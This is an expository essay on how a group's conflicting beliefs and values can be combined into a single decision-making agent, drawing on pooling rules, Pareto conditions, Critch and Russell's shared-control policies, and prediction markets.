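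Both composites oppose the duel at first, although both gentlemen want it. If the composite with the linear pool conditioned its old probabilities on the news, it would give the first gentleman a 0.83 chance of winning and come to favor the duel slightly, with an expected utility of 0.08. Instead, it pools the gentlemen's new probabilities and still opposes the duel. So it can't carry out the plan "fight if there turns out to be no better weapon", which it approved of before the news. The composite with the logarithmic pool comes to favor the duel slightly under either calculation.

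Dietrich proves that this is no accident. He looks for rules that turn members' expected-utility preferences into a composite's expected-utility preferences and satisfy three conditions:

- **Dynamic rationality.** When all members learn that an event has happened, the composite's new preferences are its old ones conditioned on that event.
- **Minimal Pareto.** If all members have the same probabilities for *every* event and are all indifferent between two options, the composite is indifferent too.
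- **Continuity.** Slight changes in the members' preferences never make the composite's preferences jump.

The only rules that satisfy all three conditions are those that Dietrich calls linear-geometric, assuming that there are at least three states, that there is always a state that every member considers possible, and that the members' values stay fixed while their beliefs vary. Under these rules, the composite's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, and its probabilities are a logarithmic pool of theirs, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

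The weights for values and for beliefs are separate. Mara and Tom could give Mara more influence over the probability of frost and still count Tom's sleep as much as her fruit. If the members' values can change too, the weights may depend on those values but not on anyone's beliefs. As with logarithmic pools of beliefs alone, the result also covers events that only one member learns about, as long as everyone's beliefs have positive weight.

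Economists routinely model households, firms and governments as single rational agents, without describing the people inside them. Dietrich sees his theorem as support for this practice, because it shows that members with conflicting beliefs and values can form such an agent. A linear-geometric composite passes all three tests for having an expectation. We can compute its probabilities, they are consistent with one another and change by conditioning, and they determine what it does.

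### Which shared preferences the composite must override

A linear-geometric composite that gives positive weight to every member's values prefers one option to another whenever every member prefers what that option gives in each state. It also follows the members when their shared preference is between lotteries whose chances they agree on in every state, or when they share all their beliefs. It can override a shared preference only if that preference depends on the probabilities of the states and the members disagree about some of those probabilities.

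In many such cases, unless the composite takes one member's beliefs as its own, it has to override some shared preferences that are directly spurious, like the first agreement to fight the duel. Gilboa and colleagues were willing to accept this. A linear-geometric composite also has to override some preferences that their restricted Pareto condition protects, where members agree on the probability of everything that matters to the choice but disagree about something else.

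The Acme board's unanimous wish to buy the stockbroker's first ticket is one of these, since a logarithmic pool would have made the board decline it. One could defend declining the ticket by calling the members' agreement indirectly spurious, because the anvil optimists and the balloon optimists reached the same probability from opposite views about the factories.

The defense is less convincing in the earlier orchard example. Both partners gave frost a probability of 0.5, but Mara was almost sure that any frost would be hard and Tom that it would be light. If either kind would destroy the unprotected fruit, both partners would want to pay for protection. But the logarithmic pool gives frost a probability of only 0.22, so the partnership leaves the trees unprotected, even though the partners want the same thing and agree on the only probability that affects the decision. Someone who believed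 that one of them was right, but didn't know which, would also pay.

The partnership would have paid if it had used a linear pool, but then its plans could change for no good reason when the partners learned something. Dietrich conjectures that any well-behaved rule that satisfies both dynamic rationality and the restricted Pareto condition must take all its beliefs from a single member.

The outcome in the orchard also depends on how finely the partners divide the weather. Dietrich replies that an ideal agent would always use the finest possible division, so it would never face this problem. Real groups can't do this, but he points out that linear pools aren't fully stable in practice either, because people who become aware of new distinctions often revise their probabilities for the old events. If Mara had never thought about light frosts before Tom mentioned them, her probability for frost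 might not have stayed at 0.5.

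## Composites that keep a set of expectations instead of one

Mara and Tom could also keep their probabilities separate. The partnership would then hold both distributions, one giving frost 0.8 and the other 0.2, and would prefer one option to another only if both distributions supported the preference. The economist Truman Bewley proposed this rule for a single person who finds several distributions plausible. She judges option f to be at least as good as option g exactly when f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under every distribution. For a group with one distribution per member, the rule requires unanimity.

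Protection costs 4, and going without it has an expected utility of −8 by Mara's probabilities and −2 by Tom's, so the partnership has no preference between paying and going without. Both partners would want to pay at a price below 2, and neither would at a price above 8. If the partnership were indifferent at a price of 4, it would pay at 3.9, but it still has no preference at that price. Economists call such preferences incomplete.

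The partnership must still either run the heaters tonight or leave them off. It could stick with whatever it has already arranged, or it could use a further rule to compare the options that its set of expectations leaves unranked. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) describes a family of such rules, which value each option somewhere between its lowest and its highest expected utility. The most cautious rule always uses the lowest, which is −8 for going without protection, so under that rule the partnership pays for protection.

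This makes the partnership decisive but still doesn't give it a single probability. Suppose someone sells a ticket that pays 10 if there is frost. A cautious partnership without protection would pay up to 8 for the ticket, because owning it would mean that it no longer mattered to them whether frost came. If they had already bought protection, the ticket would be a plain bet on frost, and they would value it using Tom's probability and pay no more than 2. An agent with one probability for frost would value the ticket the same in both cases.

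### Every belief with every value

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a rule for groups whose members differ in values as well as beliefs. He puts the members' probability distributions in one set and their utility functions in another, then adds the averages within each set. The group may choose any option that has the highest expected utility under at least one pairing of a distribution and a utility function from these sets.

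The averages can change which options the partnership may choose. Suppose Mara and Tom could also buy row covers, which cost 2 and would save 6 of the 10 in a frost. Mara expects −5.2 from the covers and prefers full protection. Tom expects −2.8 and prefers to do nothing. But at a frost probability of 0.4, the expected value is −3.6 for the covers and −4 for either alternative. Levi's rule therefore allows the partnership to buy the covers, although neither partner ranks them first.

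Levi was thinking of people who want to settle their differences by inquiry and so begin by suspending judgment between their opinions. It makes sense for them to consider mixed pairings, since Dick may be right about the event while Jane is right about how good the middle prize is.

Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish object that mixed pairings can permit an option that every member rejects. In their example, Dick and Jane both prefer a slightly improved gamble F to gamble G. The table shows the case where the improvement is an extra 0.01 chance of the best prize.

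| | Expected utility of improved F | Expected utility of G |
|---|---|---|
| Dick's belief and Dick's values | 0.0495 | 0.0395 |
| Jane's belief and Jane's values | 0.1305 | 0.1205 |
| Dick's belief and Jane's values | 0.0735 | 0.0935 |
| Jane's belief and Dick's values | 0.0585 | 0.0785 |

G ranks higher in both mixed pairings, so Levi's rule permits the group to choose it. Seidenfeld and his colleagues would instead keep each member's beliefs paired with that member's values. The composite then holds only the pairs in the first two rows, and it must choose the improved F. It can't add the averages either, because no compromise between the two pairs is possible. The drawback is that the composite no longer has beliefs separate from its values. Whether it should use 0.1 or 0.3 as the event's probability depends on whose values it is using.

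Levi answered in *Pareto unanimity and consensus* (1990, online 2012) and in *Value Commitments, Value Conflict, and the Separability of Belief and Value* (1999, online 2022), where he defended using every pairing. As the second title suggests, the dispute is about whether a group can suspend judgment on the facts independently of its values. In the 1999 paper, Levi also replied to Stephen Leeds's objection that Levi's criterion of choice depends on how finely one divides the possible consequences. Logarithmic pools have the same difficulty.

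The objection from Dick and Jane is only as strong as the Pareto condition it relies on, and their agreement about F is spurious. Mixed pairings can help detect such agreement. Kurata and Nakamura extend a condition by Billot and Qu under which a composite must follow a shared preference only if all the members would keep it after adopting one another's beliefs. Dick and Jane's preference doesn't meet this condition, because Jane would switch to G if she adopted Dick's belief. Levi's rule seems reasonable for a group that is starting an inquiry. It is harder to defend when an agent must choose tonight on behalf of Dick and Jane as they are, because the rule could let the agent pick something both of them consider worse.

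### When members withhold judgment

So far each member has had exact probabilities, but members may also be unable to compare some options. The usual Pareto condition then misses some kinds of agreement. If half a committee prefers a reform to the status quo and the other half can't decide, nobody on the committee judges the status quo to be at least as good as the reform. Kurata and Nakamura propose a second condition for such cases, Pareto*, which requires that if no member judges f to be at least as good as g, the composite doesn't either.

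This can fail badly, even though it sounds harmless. In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, are considering a reform. There are two possible states, A and B, and both politicians find any probability of A from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible. The reform gives Ann a utility of 30 in state A and −70 in state B, and gives Bob the reverse. The status quo gives both of them 0. Neither can judge the status quo to be at least as good, because Ann expects 10 from the reform if the probability of A is 0.8, and Bob expects 10 if it is 0.2. Under Pareto*, the composite therefore can't judge the status quo to be at least as good either. But if the composite weights their utilities equally, the reform yields −20 in both states, so the status quo is better whatever the composite believes.

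Kurata and Nakamura prove that the problem is general if, for each member, some pair of outcomes matters only to that member. Under Pareto*, the composite can give weight to several members' values only if those members all have the same single probability distribution. Otherwise it must take its values from one member. Under the ordinary Pareto condition, it is enough for those members to share one plausible distribution.

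Ann and Bob find the same probabilities plausible, but their agreement is spurious because each relies on a different one. Kurata and Nakamura therefore restrict both conditions to choices where all members rank the relevant outcomes alike. The restricted Pareto condition allows the composite's set to include only weighted averages of plausible probabilities, one from each member. The restricted Pareto* condition requires the set to include at least one weighted average for every way of picking one plausible probability from each member.

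Suppose Bob now has Ann's utilities, so that both want the reform only if state A has a probability above 0.7. Ann finds probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8 plausible, and Bob finds those from 0.2 to 0.3 plausible. The restricted Pareto condition alone would let the composite settle on 0.8 and adopt the reform, although Ann is undecided and Bob is against it. Restricted Pareto* prevents this by requiring the composite to include some probability between Ann's 0.6 and Bob's 0.3.

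A single probability of 0.5 would satisfy both conditions here. But if Ann and Bob both found every probability from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible, the composite would have to keep the whole range, because it must include any probability they both find plausible. On this account, a composite needs a set when its members share the same indecision, not merely because they disagree. Mara and Tom each have an exact probability, so the partnership may use any single number from 0.2 to 0.8.

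In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) find a parallel result for members who know the probabilities but are unsure of their own tastes. For each way of picking one utility function per member, Pareto* requires the composite to have a utility function that is a weighted sum of the picks.

### When one prediction is enough

Members may also disagree about what they are going to learn. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Preferences with Multiple Forecasts*, imagine a government that offers job seekers a menu of jobs, from which each will choose after learning more about the labor market. Under each belief a member might end up with, some job on the menu has the highest expected utility. The menu's value to her is the average of these highest expected utilities across her possible beliefs.

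Suppose one of two skills will be in demand, and each is equally likely. One menu has two specialist jobs, each worth 10 if its skill is in demand and 0 if not. The other has a single stable job worth 6. Alice expects to learn which skill is in demand before she chooses, so the specialist menu is worth 10 to her. Bob expects to learn nothing, so it is worth 5 to him. Although they agree about the labor market today, a government that requires unanimity can't rank the two menus.

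Nakamura and Yanagita compare unanimity with the opposite rule, which ranks F at least as high as G if any member's prediction supports that. This rule never leaves two menus unranked, but its rankings may not be transitive. In the orchard, Mara's probabilities make paying 4 for protection at least as good as doing nothing, and Tom's make doing nothing at least as good as paying 3.9. But no member's probabilities make paying 4 at least as good as paying 3.9. Both rules rank one option strictly above another when every member does. When members disagree, unanimity leaves the options unranked, while the other rule ranks them as equal.

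A broader class of rules counts F as at least as good as G if every member of some designated subgroup does. Unanimity is the case where the only subgroup is the whole group, and the opposite rule is the case where each member alone is a subgroup. With three members and every pair as a subgroup, the result is majority rule. In general, these rules may both leave some pairs unranked and produce intransitive rankings.

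*Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) shows how to remove the gaps using two checks. The first is whether some subgroup unanimously supports f over g, and the second is whether every subgroup has at least one member who does. If f counts as at least as good as g when it passes either check, the ranking is complete, because when no subgroup unanimously supports f, each contains someone who prefers g, so g passes the second check. Requiring f to pass both checks corresponds instead to a weakened form of transitivity.

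### Committees whose members have vetoes

In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth (2019) argues that gaps needn't leave an agent open to exploitation. He describes a committee that orders pizza and changes its order only if every member approves. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. The committee will trade a plain pizza for one with either topping, but it won't then trade that pizza for one with only the other topping.

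No member approves a trade that lowers its own utility, so no series of trades leaves any member worse off. Nobody can lead the committee through a circle of trades and charge it at each step. Conversely, Wentworth argues that any system whose preferences cover finitely many options and contain no cycles can be described as a committee of this kind. Each member has a utility scale (the pizza committee needs two), and the system prefers B to A exactly when B is higher on all the scales.

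Such a committee's decisions depend on its history. Either Mara or Tom can block a new standing order for frost protection or the cancellation of an existing one, so whether the heaters run tonight depends on whether an order was already in place.

Vetoes would also have protected Acme's board from the stockbroker. The board would still have bought the first ticket, because both blocs wanted it. After the anvil factory failed, the balloon optimists would have vetoed the second ticket, which cost $18,000 but was worth only about $12,300 to them. The board would then have held an ordinary bet on the balloons. More generally, if each member conditions on the evidence and approves only trades that she expects to be profitable, she expects the whole series to at least break even, so a guaranteed loss is impossible.

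That argument starts from a committee. Wentworth conjectured the reverse, that any system that can't be exploited under uncertainty is equivalent to a committee whose members each have their own probabilities and utilities. He left this as an open problem.

### Trading vetoes away

Wentworth later changed his mind about whether such committees do as well as they can. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) describes two friends, John and David, who rank three pizzas differently.

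| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| David's utility | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| John's utility | 2 | 3 | 1 |

John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni, though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto with some probability. Suppose that two thirds of the time they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni, and the rest of the time they have mushroom and are offered anchovy. Without a contract, they keep what they have. If both always gave up their vetoes, David would gain nothing on average. But if John always gives up his veto and David does so half the time, they still end up with anchovy two thirds of the time, and they get pepperoni instead of mushroom the rest of the time. Pepperoni is worth one unit more than mushroom to each of them, so each gains a third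 of a unit on average.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that members can gain in this way whenever the group prefers one option to another but has no preference between a third option and either of them. Once contracts have removed all such cases, a single utility function describes the group's preferences. They developed the argument partly in response to Elliott Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences in designing AI systems that can be shut down.

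Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the argument assumes shared beliefs about which offers will come, which is a serious limitation for this question. Suppose John gives a probability of 0.8 to having mushroom and being offered anchovy, and David gives it 0.2, with the other situation making up the rest. David will sign only if he gives up his veto less than half as often as John does, and John will sign only if David gives his up more than twice as often as John does, so no contract of this kind suits them both. They suggest that bets or insurance might rescue the argument, since people with different beliefs can find those attractive. But the example of Dick and Jane shows that when beliefs and values both differ, even a contract that respects everything the members agree on usually can't give the group one probability distribution and one utility function.

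The argument also needs members who think ahead when they sign the contract but look only one step ahead when they trade, which Wentworth and Lorell recognize is odd. If John and David could see both offers coming, they could agree to accept anchovy and then pepperoni, since that leaves both better off than keeping mushroom. They would still have no general preference between anchovy and the other two. If they couldn't see the second offer coming, they wouldn't know they had missed anything and would feel no pressure to change. This objection is weaker if they know how often each offer comes but not which will come next, because they could then gain from a contract. Even so, contracts take time to negotiate, and people who hide what they want may fail to reach one that would benefit everybody.

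### Whether a set is one expectation

A set of expectations does badly on the computation test because it gives the partnership a range for frost, from 0.2 to 0.8, instead of a single number.

A set of expectations does better on coherence than either kind of average. When the partners hear a forecast, the result is the same whether they condition on it separately or the partnership conditions both distributions. The set also keeps what the members agree on. For example, Acme's two factories stay independent in every distribution the board holds, unless the board adds the averages of those distributions, as Levi's rule requires. Those averages bring back the linear pool's unwanted correlation.

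The guidance test gives a mixed result. The partners' probabilities determine what the partnership does about frost protection when the price is 1 or 9, but not when it is 4. At 4, the vetoes leave the standing order in place, so the partnership would do the same thing if Mara's probability were 0.5 and Tom's were 0.3. The partnership has a single expectation of its own only where Mara and Tom already share it.

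## Joint plans in which influence follows predictive success

So far Mara and Tom have decided one night at a time. They could instead agree in the fall on a plan for the whole season that specifies what the partnership will do after every possible run of weather. Such a plan lets them bet against each other, because it can favor the wishes of whoever forecasts better. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, proved that when members disagree, the plans they cannot all improve on contain such a bet.

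In this setup, the members choose a policy for an agent that will act for all of them, such as a robot or a corporation, before the agent has observed anything. The policy specifies an action, or a lottery between actions, for each possible history of what the agent has seen and done. Each member judges a policy by her own utility function and her own beliefs about how the world works. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one member without being worse for another.

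Critch and Russell hope that if countries or companies can share control of a powerful AI system on attractive terms, they will have less reason to race each other to build their own.

### A bet about a cake

Alice and Bob own a robot that is about to receive a cake. The robot can give each of them half or give the whole cake to one of them. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the color. For each of them, no cake is worth 0, half a cake is worth 20 and a whole cake is worth 30.

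If the robot always halves the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If they instead tell it to give the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, so both prefer the bet.

A robot that gives their utilities fixed weights can't carry out this plan. Once it has seen a red cake, only the weights matter:

| Weights after red (Alice, Bob) | Alice gets it all | They share | Bob gets it all |
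|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 and 0.5 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Moved to 0.9 and 0.1 | 27 | 20 | 3 |

With equal fixed weights, the robot halves the cake. In the second row, each person's weight is their starting weight times the probability they gave to red. This makes the weights 9 to 1, so Alice gets the cake.

Other fixed weights don't help. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always halves the cake. Below 1/3 it always gives Bob everything, and above 2/3 it always gives Alice everything. At exactly 1/3, halving the cake and giving it all to Bob score the same, so the robot could choose between them based on the color. But Alice would never get more than half, so she couldn't expect more than 20. With moving weights, any starting weight for Alice between 2/11 and 9/11 produces the bet.

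A shift in the weights doesn't always change the decision. If half a cake were worth 28 to both Alice and Bob, the robot would halve a red cake even with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Both would want this, since a guaranteed 28 is better than an expected 27.

### Why the weights move

The proof is short. Members can choose between policies by drawing lots at the start, so if two pairs of expected utilities are within their reach, every pair on the straight line between them is too. It follows that every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, with weights w₁ and w₂ that are not negative and add up to 1. We can split this sum according to what the agent observes first:

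w₁E₁(U₁) + w₂E₂(U₂) = Σ [w₁P₁(o)E₁(U₁ given o) + w₂P₂(o)E₂(U₂ given o)],

where the sum on the right runs over the possible observations o. The policy can choose a different action after each observation, so it has to maximize each bracket separately. Inside the bracket, each member's starting weight comes multiplied by the probability she gave to o.

The same step works for later observations. According to Critch and Russell's theorem, after any history the agent must choose the action with the highest value of

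w₁ × P₁(observations so far) × E₁(U₁) + w₂ × P₂(observations so far) × E₂(U₂).

Here the agent calculates each member's expected utility from that member's own beliefs, given the history and the action, so it never evaluates Alice's utility with Bob's probabilities. The observation probabilities are conditional on the agent's past actions, so members gain no influence by predicting what the agent will do.

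Influence already followed predictive success in the average of Dick and Jane's expected utilities. If the event happened, influence shifted toward Jane, who had given it a higher probability than Dick had, and this changed the composite's preference for the middle prize.

If all members share the same beliefs, every observation multiplies their weights by the same number, so the ratios between the weights never change. Critch and Russell thus recover Harsanyi's fixed weights as a special case. These ratios also stay fixed if members agree only on how probable the agent's observations are, even if they disagree about things the agent will never get evidence on.

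### What happens over a season

Suppose Mara gives frost a probability of 0.8 every night and Tom gives it 0.2. Each frost multiplies the ratio of Mara's weight to Tom's by four, and each mild night divides it by four. If they start with equal weights and there are 18 frosts in 30 nights, the ratio ends at 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1. Frost came on 60 percent of the nights, so neither forecast was right, but Mara's was closer and she now has almost all the influence.

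If frost came on half the nights in the long run, the partners would be equally wrong. QuantEcon's lecture notes *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets* cover this case for a planner who divides goods between two people. Their shares swing between values near 0 and values near 1 and never settle. In the notes' simulations, a fair coin flip determines which person's model generates the data each period. The first person's model is closer to the resulting mixture, and her average share grows from 50 to 92 percent over 100 periods.

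Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, had shown something similar for a large class of economies. In any Pareto-optimal allocation in these economies, only people's beliefs and how heavily they discount the future determine who still consumes anything in the long run.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, programmed an agent of this kind to move around a simulated grid. The first member wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that one move in five would slip to a neighboring square. In a world without slipping, the agent set out for goal 2 but turned toward goal 1 after eight successful moves. By then the second member's weight relative to the first's had fallen to 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent, of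 its starting value. In a world with slipping, the agent slipped on its first move. The first member had considered that impossible, so she lost all her weight at once, and no later observation could have restored it.

The second member's loss is harsh because he had little reason to change his mind about the ice. By his own model, eight successes in a row had about a 17 percent chance of happening. He lost the agent's help because someone else had predicted those moves better.

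### One agent, unsure whose model is true

Critch and Russell's Mixture Lemma characterizes the same policies in terms of a single agent. A hidden coin has landed on "Alice" with probability w₁ or on "Bob" with probability w₂. The world works as the person named by the coin believes, and the agent's utility is that person's. By the lemma, a policy is Pareto-optimal for Alice and Bob if and only if it is the best policy for this agent for some choice of w₁ and w₂.

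The agent never sees the coin, but its observations are evidence about how the coin landed. With equal starting weights, the agent gives "Alice" a probability of 0.5. After seeing a red cake, it uses Bayes' rule to raise this to 0.9. The members' weights at each point are the agent's current probabilities for the coin.

This gives the composite a complete probability distribution that neither member holds. Before the cake arrives, the robot gives red a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, while Alice keeps her 0.9 and Bob his 0.1. The robot's probability is a linear pool of theirs. Its weights change exactly as Raiffa's correction requires, so it avoids the usual problem linear pools have with new evidence and passes the coherence test.

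The guidance test is harder. Another robot with the same probability of 0.5 for red and the plain average of Alice's and Bob's utilities would always halve the cake. To settle the bet, a robot also has to treat red as a sign that Alice's utility is the one to maximize. Its actions depend on its joint distribution over the color and the coin, so its probability for red alone isn't enough to explain them.

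The composite avoids the impossibility results for members with different beliefs and values because its utility depends on whose model is true. This lets the robot give weight to both Alice and Bob. It has a single expectation only because belief and value are tied together. If we separate them, the impossibility results apply again, as they did to Dick and Jane.

Critch (2017) calls the hidden coin "merely a fiction" in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, which gives an earlier version of the theorem. Neither Alice nor Bob thinks that a red cake is evidence that Alice's enjoyment matters more than Bob's. But Critch suggests that the fiction might describe the experience of a person whose mind was roughly a mixture of several outlooks, each with its own beliefs and values. For that person, shifting toward one outlook after an observation might feel like discovering the answer to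 a moral question.

We should also be cautious about the robot's 0.5 because it depends on the units in which we measure Alice's utility. If those units were half as large, a whole cake would be worth 60 to her and half a cake 40. Starting weights of 1/3 for Alice and 2/3 for Bob would then lead to the same choices as before, but the robot's probability for red would be 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.1, or about 0.37. We can't tell from the robot's behavior which figure is right. That depends on how we compare Alice's pleasure with Bob's, and the robot has no definite expectation until someone fixes that comparison.

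### Disagreement that survives discussion

The theorem assumes that the members have common knowledge of the policy and of one another's beliefs when they adopt it. It also assumes what Critch and Russell call a persistent disagreement, in which neither member wants to revise her opinion after learning what the other believes. Without such a disagreement, Alice should hesitate before betting. If Bob is so sure that the cake is green because he has talked to the baker, she would do better to ask him about it. Critch suggests that she might even give up some of her starting weight in exchange for what he knows.

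Critch doubts that people often reach this point. In an interview with Filan (2020), he said that when a disagreement seems to persist, a longer conversation always reveals some confusion, miscommunication or difference in information. He was explaining why he thinks Aumann's theorem has little bearing on real disputes, but the same doubt applies to his own theorem. He also acknowledged that people change their minds by thinking, without observing anything new, which the framework does not account for.

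The agent also needs a full memory, since its policy may depend on everything it has observed and done, including any lots it drew at the start. A partnership that forgot last month's weather couldn't tell how much influence Mara had earned. In simple cases, it would be enough to keep track of the weights and each member's current beliefs.

### A reason to hide one's confidence

Whoever applies the rule also has to find out what the members believe. One referee of the 2018 paper thought the rule would prevent cheating, because members gain influence from models that explain the observations well (NeurIPS, 2018). Critch was less confident and listed honest reporting among the unsolved problems.

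The cake example shows that he was right to worry. Suppose the starting weights are equal, Bob reports his beliefs honestly, and Alice claims that red and green are equally likely. After red, the weights are 5 to 1 in her favor, so she still gets the whole cake. After green, they are only 9 to 5 in Bob's favor, which isn't enough to get him more than half. Given her real beliefs, Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20, or 29. Bob expects 18, less than if they had agreed to share.

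Bob can do the same. The table gives what Alice and Bob really expect, in that order:

| | Bob reports 90% green | Bob reports 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Alice reports 90% red | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| Alice reports 50% | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

Whatever Bob reports, Alice does better by claiming 50 percent than by telling the truth, and the same goes for Bob. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because if both claim 50 percent, the robot always halves the cake and they lose everything they hoped to gain from the bet. The referee overlooks that Alice needs only enough influence after red to win the cake, and can use the rest to protect herself against green.

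### Whether the bet is really an improvement

Alice and Bob like the bet only because they hold opposite beliefs, so their agreement is as spurious as the duelists'. If red has probability p, the bet gives Alice an expected 30p and Bob an expected 30(1 − p). These add up to 30, whereas halving the cake gives them a total of 40, so no single probability for red makes the bet better than halving for both of them.

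*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* argues that Pareto improvements are less compelling when the people involved hold different beliefs about uncertain outcomes. It contrasts trades that depend on such differences with ordinary ones. In an ordinary trade, two people might each start with an apple and a banana. The first values an apple as much as two bananas, and the second values a banana as much as two apples. If the first takes both apples and the second takes both bananas, both are better off and neither has to be mistaken.

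The objection is strongest when an outsider imposes such a bet on people. Alice and Bob choose the policy themselves, and we usually let adults bet. But Critch told Filan that he doesn't see his result as a recommendation. He worried that people might sign up for a long-running system because it looked good by their own mistaken beliefs, and then lose more and more of their say in it. He described a trade-off between cooperation and fairness. Letting people bet on their disagreements attracts more of them to a joint plan, but it is hard on those who turn out to be wrong. He would like members to share their information first, so that fewer of them bet from ignorance. Another NeurIPS referee doubted that people would insist on a Pareto-optimal plan, since they often prefer a fairer one.

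### A loser who can leave

When the robot sees a red cake, Bob learns that he will get nothing. He agreed to the plan when he expected 27 from it, but he now has a strong reason to back out. Critch and Russell therefore say that such bets can help negotiations succeed if the members are still willing to uphold the contract after the bets are settled.

Desai and colleagues looked at when the temptation would arise in their grid world. At each step they ran 100 simulations from the point of view of the second member, who was losing, to estimate how much reward he still expected. His expected reward stayed high while the agent headed for goal 2, although his weight was falling the whole time. It dropped sharply only when the agent turned. Members who watch the agent's actions rather than the weights may therefore notice very late that they are losing.

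Beker and Espino (2015), in *Short-Term Momentum and Long-Term Reversal of Returns*, worked out the best plan for a group that cannot force its members to stay. In their model, people with different beliefs share risks, but any of them can leave for good and live on their own income. Each person's weight follows her predictive record as before, but never falls below the smallest weight that keeps her from leaving. With two people whose beliefs never change, both keep consuming forever, even if one is always wrong.

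In the cake example, suppose that either person can walk out after seeing the color, and that the quarrel would leave each with something worth 12. After red, the robot must then offer Bob at least 12. It can draw lots, giving Alice the whole cake with probability 0.4 and halving it otherwise, as long as Bob has to decide before the draw. Bob then expects 0.6 × 20, or 12, and Alice expects 24. If the terms are reversed after green, each expects 0.9 × 24 + 0.1 × 12, or 22.8, before seeing the color. They lose more than half of the gain from the original bet but still do better than by always sharing.

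Economists use a similar idea for married couples. *Commitment and the dynamics of household labor supply* (2026) distinguishes couples by how firmly the spouses can commit to a plan. The spouses' weights stay constant under full commitment. Under limited commitment, the spouses keep to their plan only until one would be better off outside the household, and the weights can change over time.

The possibility that members will leave also affects what we can say the composite expects. After red, the robot will draw lots only if giving Alice the whole cake scores the same as halving it, which requires Bob's weight to be 1/3. Bayes' rule would have reduced it to 0.1. Because the weight is now set partly to keep Bob from leaving, we can no longer read it as the probability that his model is true. An agent that did so would be changing its beliefs about the world in response to Bob's bargaining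 power.

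## A market price as the expectation of its traders

Even without a joint plan, members can gain influence by predicting well if they bet against one another. Suppose Mara, Tom and their neighbors trade a contract that pays $1 if there is frost tonight and nothing if there isn't. Someone who gives frost a probability of 0.8 values the contract at 80 cents, so she expects to gain by buying it for less or selling it for more. The price at which purchases and sales balance must therefore lie between the traders' lowest and highest probabilities. Economists call such an exchange a prediction market, and many people read its price as the market's probability for the event.

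Supporters of this reading often cite the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1945 that a single price for a commodity can bring about the solution that "one single mind possessing all the information" might have reached. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, objects that the arguments for this reading have been imprecise. How a price relates to the traders' beliefs depends on how they decide how much to bet.

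### Betting a fraction of one's wealth

Someone who can make a favorable bet repeatedly maximizes her expected profit by staking everything each time, but sooner or later a loss will ruin her. If she stakes a small fixed sum, she avoids ruin but her gains don't compound. Under the Kelly rule, she stakes the amount that maximizes the expected logarithm of her wealth. In the long run, a bettor who follows this rule will almost certainly become richer than an otherwise identical bettor who doesn't. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) analyzes a market in which every trader follows it.

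Let m be the price, and consider a trader with wealth w who gives the event a probability of p. If she buys q contracts, she ends up with w + (1 − m)q if the event happens and w − mq if it doesn't. (A negative q means that she sells.) She chooses q to maximize

p ln(w + (1 − m)q) + (1 − p) ln(w − mq).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

q = w(p − m) / (m(1 − m)).

Her order is proportional to her wealth and to the gap between her probability and the price. Whenever one trader buys a contract, another sells it, so all the orders must add up to zero. The denominator is the same for everyone, so w₁(p₁ − m) + … + wₙ(pₙ − m) = 0, and therefore

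m = (w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

The price is a linear pool of the traders' probabilities, with each trader's share of the total wealth as her weight.

### Two partners and three nights

Suppose Mara and Tom are the only traders and start with $100 each. Every night Mara gives frost a probability of 0.8 and Tom gives it 0.2. The first price is 0.50, and Mara buys 120 contracts from Tom for $60. Frost comes, so the contracts pay her $120, leaving her with $160 and Tom with $40. Mara now has 80 percent of the money, so the next price is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68.

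| | Mara's wealth | Tom's wealth | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| First night | $100 | $100 | 0.50 |
| Second night, after a frost | $160 | $40 | 0.68 |
| Third night, after a night without frost | $100 | $100 | 0.50 |

Neither partner has changed their mind, but the price has moved exactly as a single Bayesian's probability would. A forecaster might believe that either Mara's probability or Tom's is right for every night, and think the two equally likely to be right. She would give the first frost a probability of 0.5. When it comes, Bayes' rule raises her probability that Mara is right to 0.8, so she gives the next frost a probability of 0.68.

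In general, each trader's wealth changes by a factor of p/m if an event happens and (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it doesn't. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability that a trader is right by the same factors. The weights in Critch and Russell's joint plans also moved this way, but the members of those plans had to agree on a policy first, while each trader in a market is only trying to get richer.

The price is also coherent over time. On the first night, the market gives equal chances to a price of 0.68 and a price of 0.32 the next day, and these average to that night's price of 0.50.

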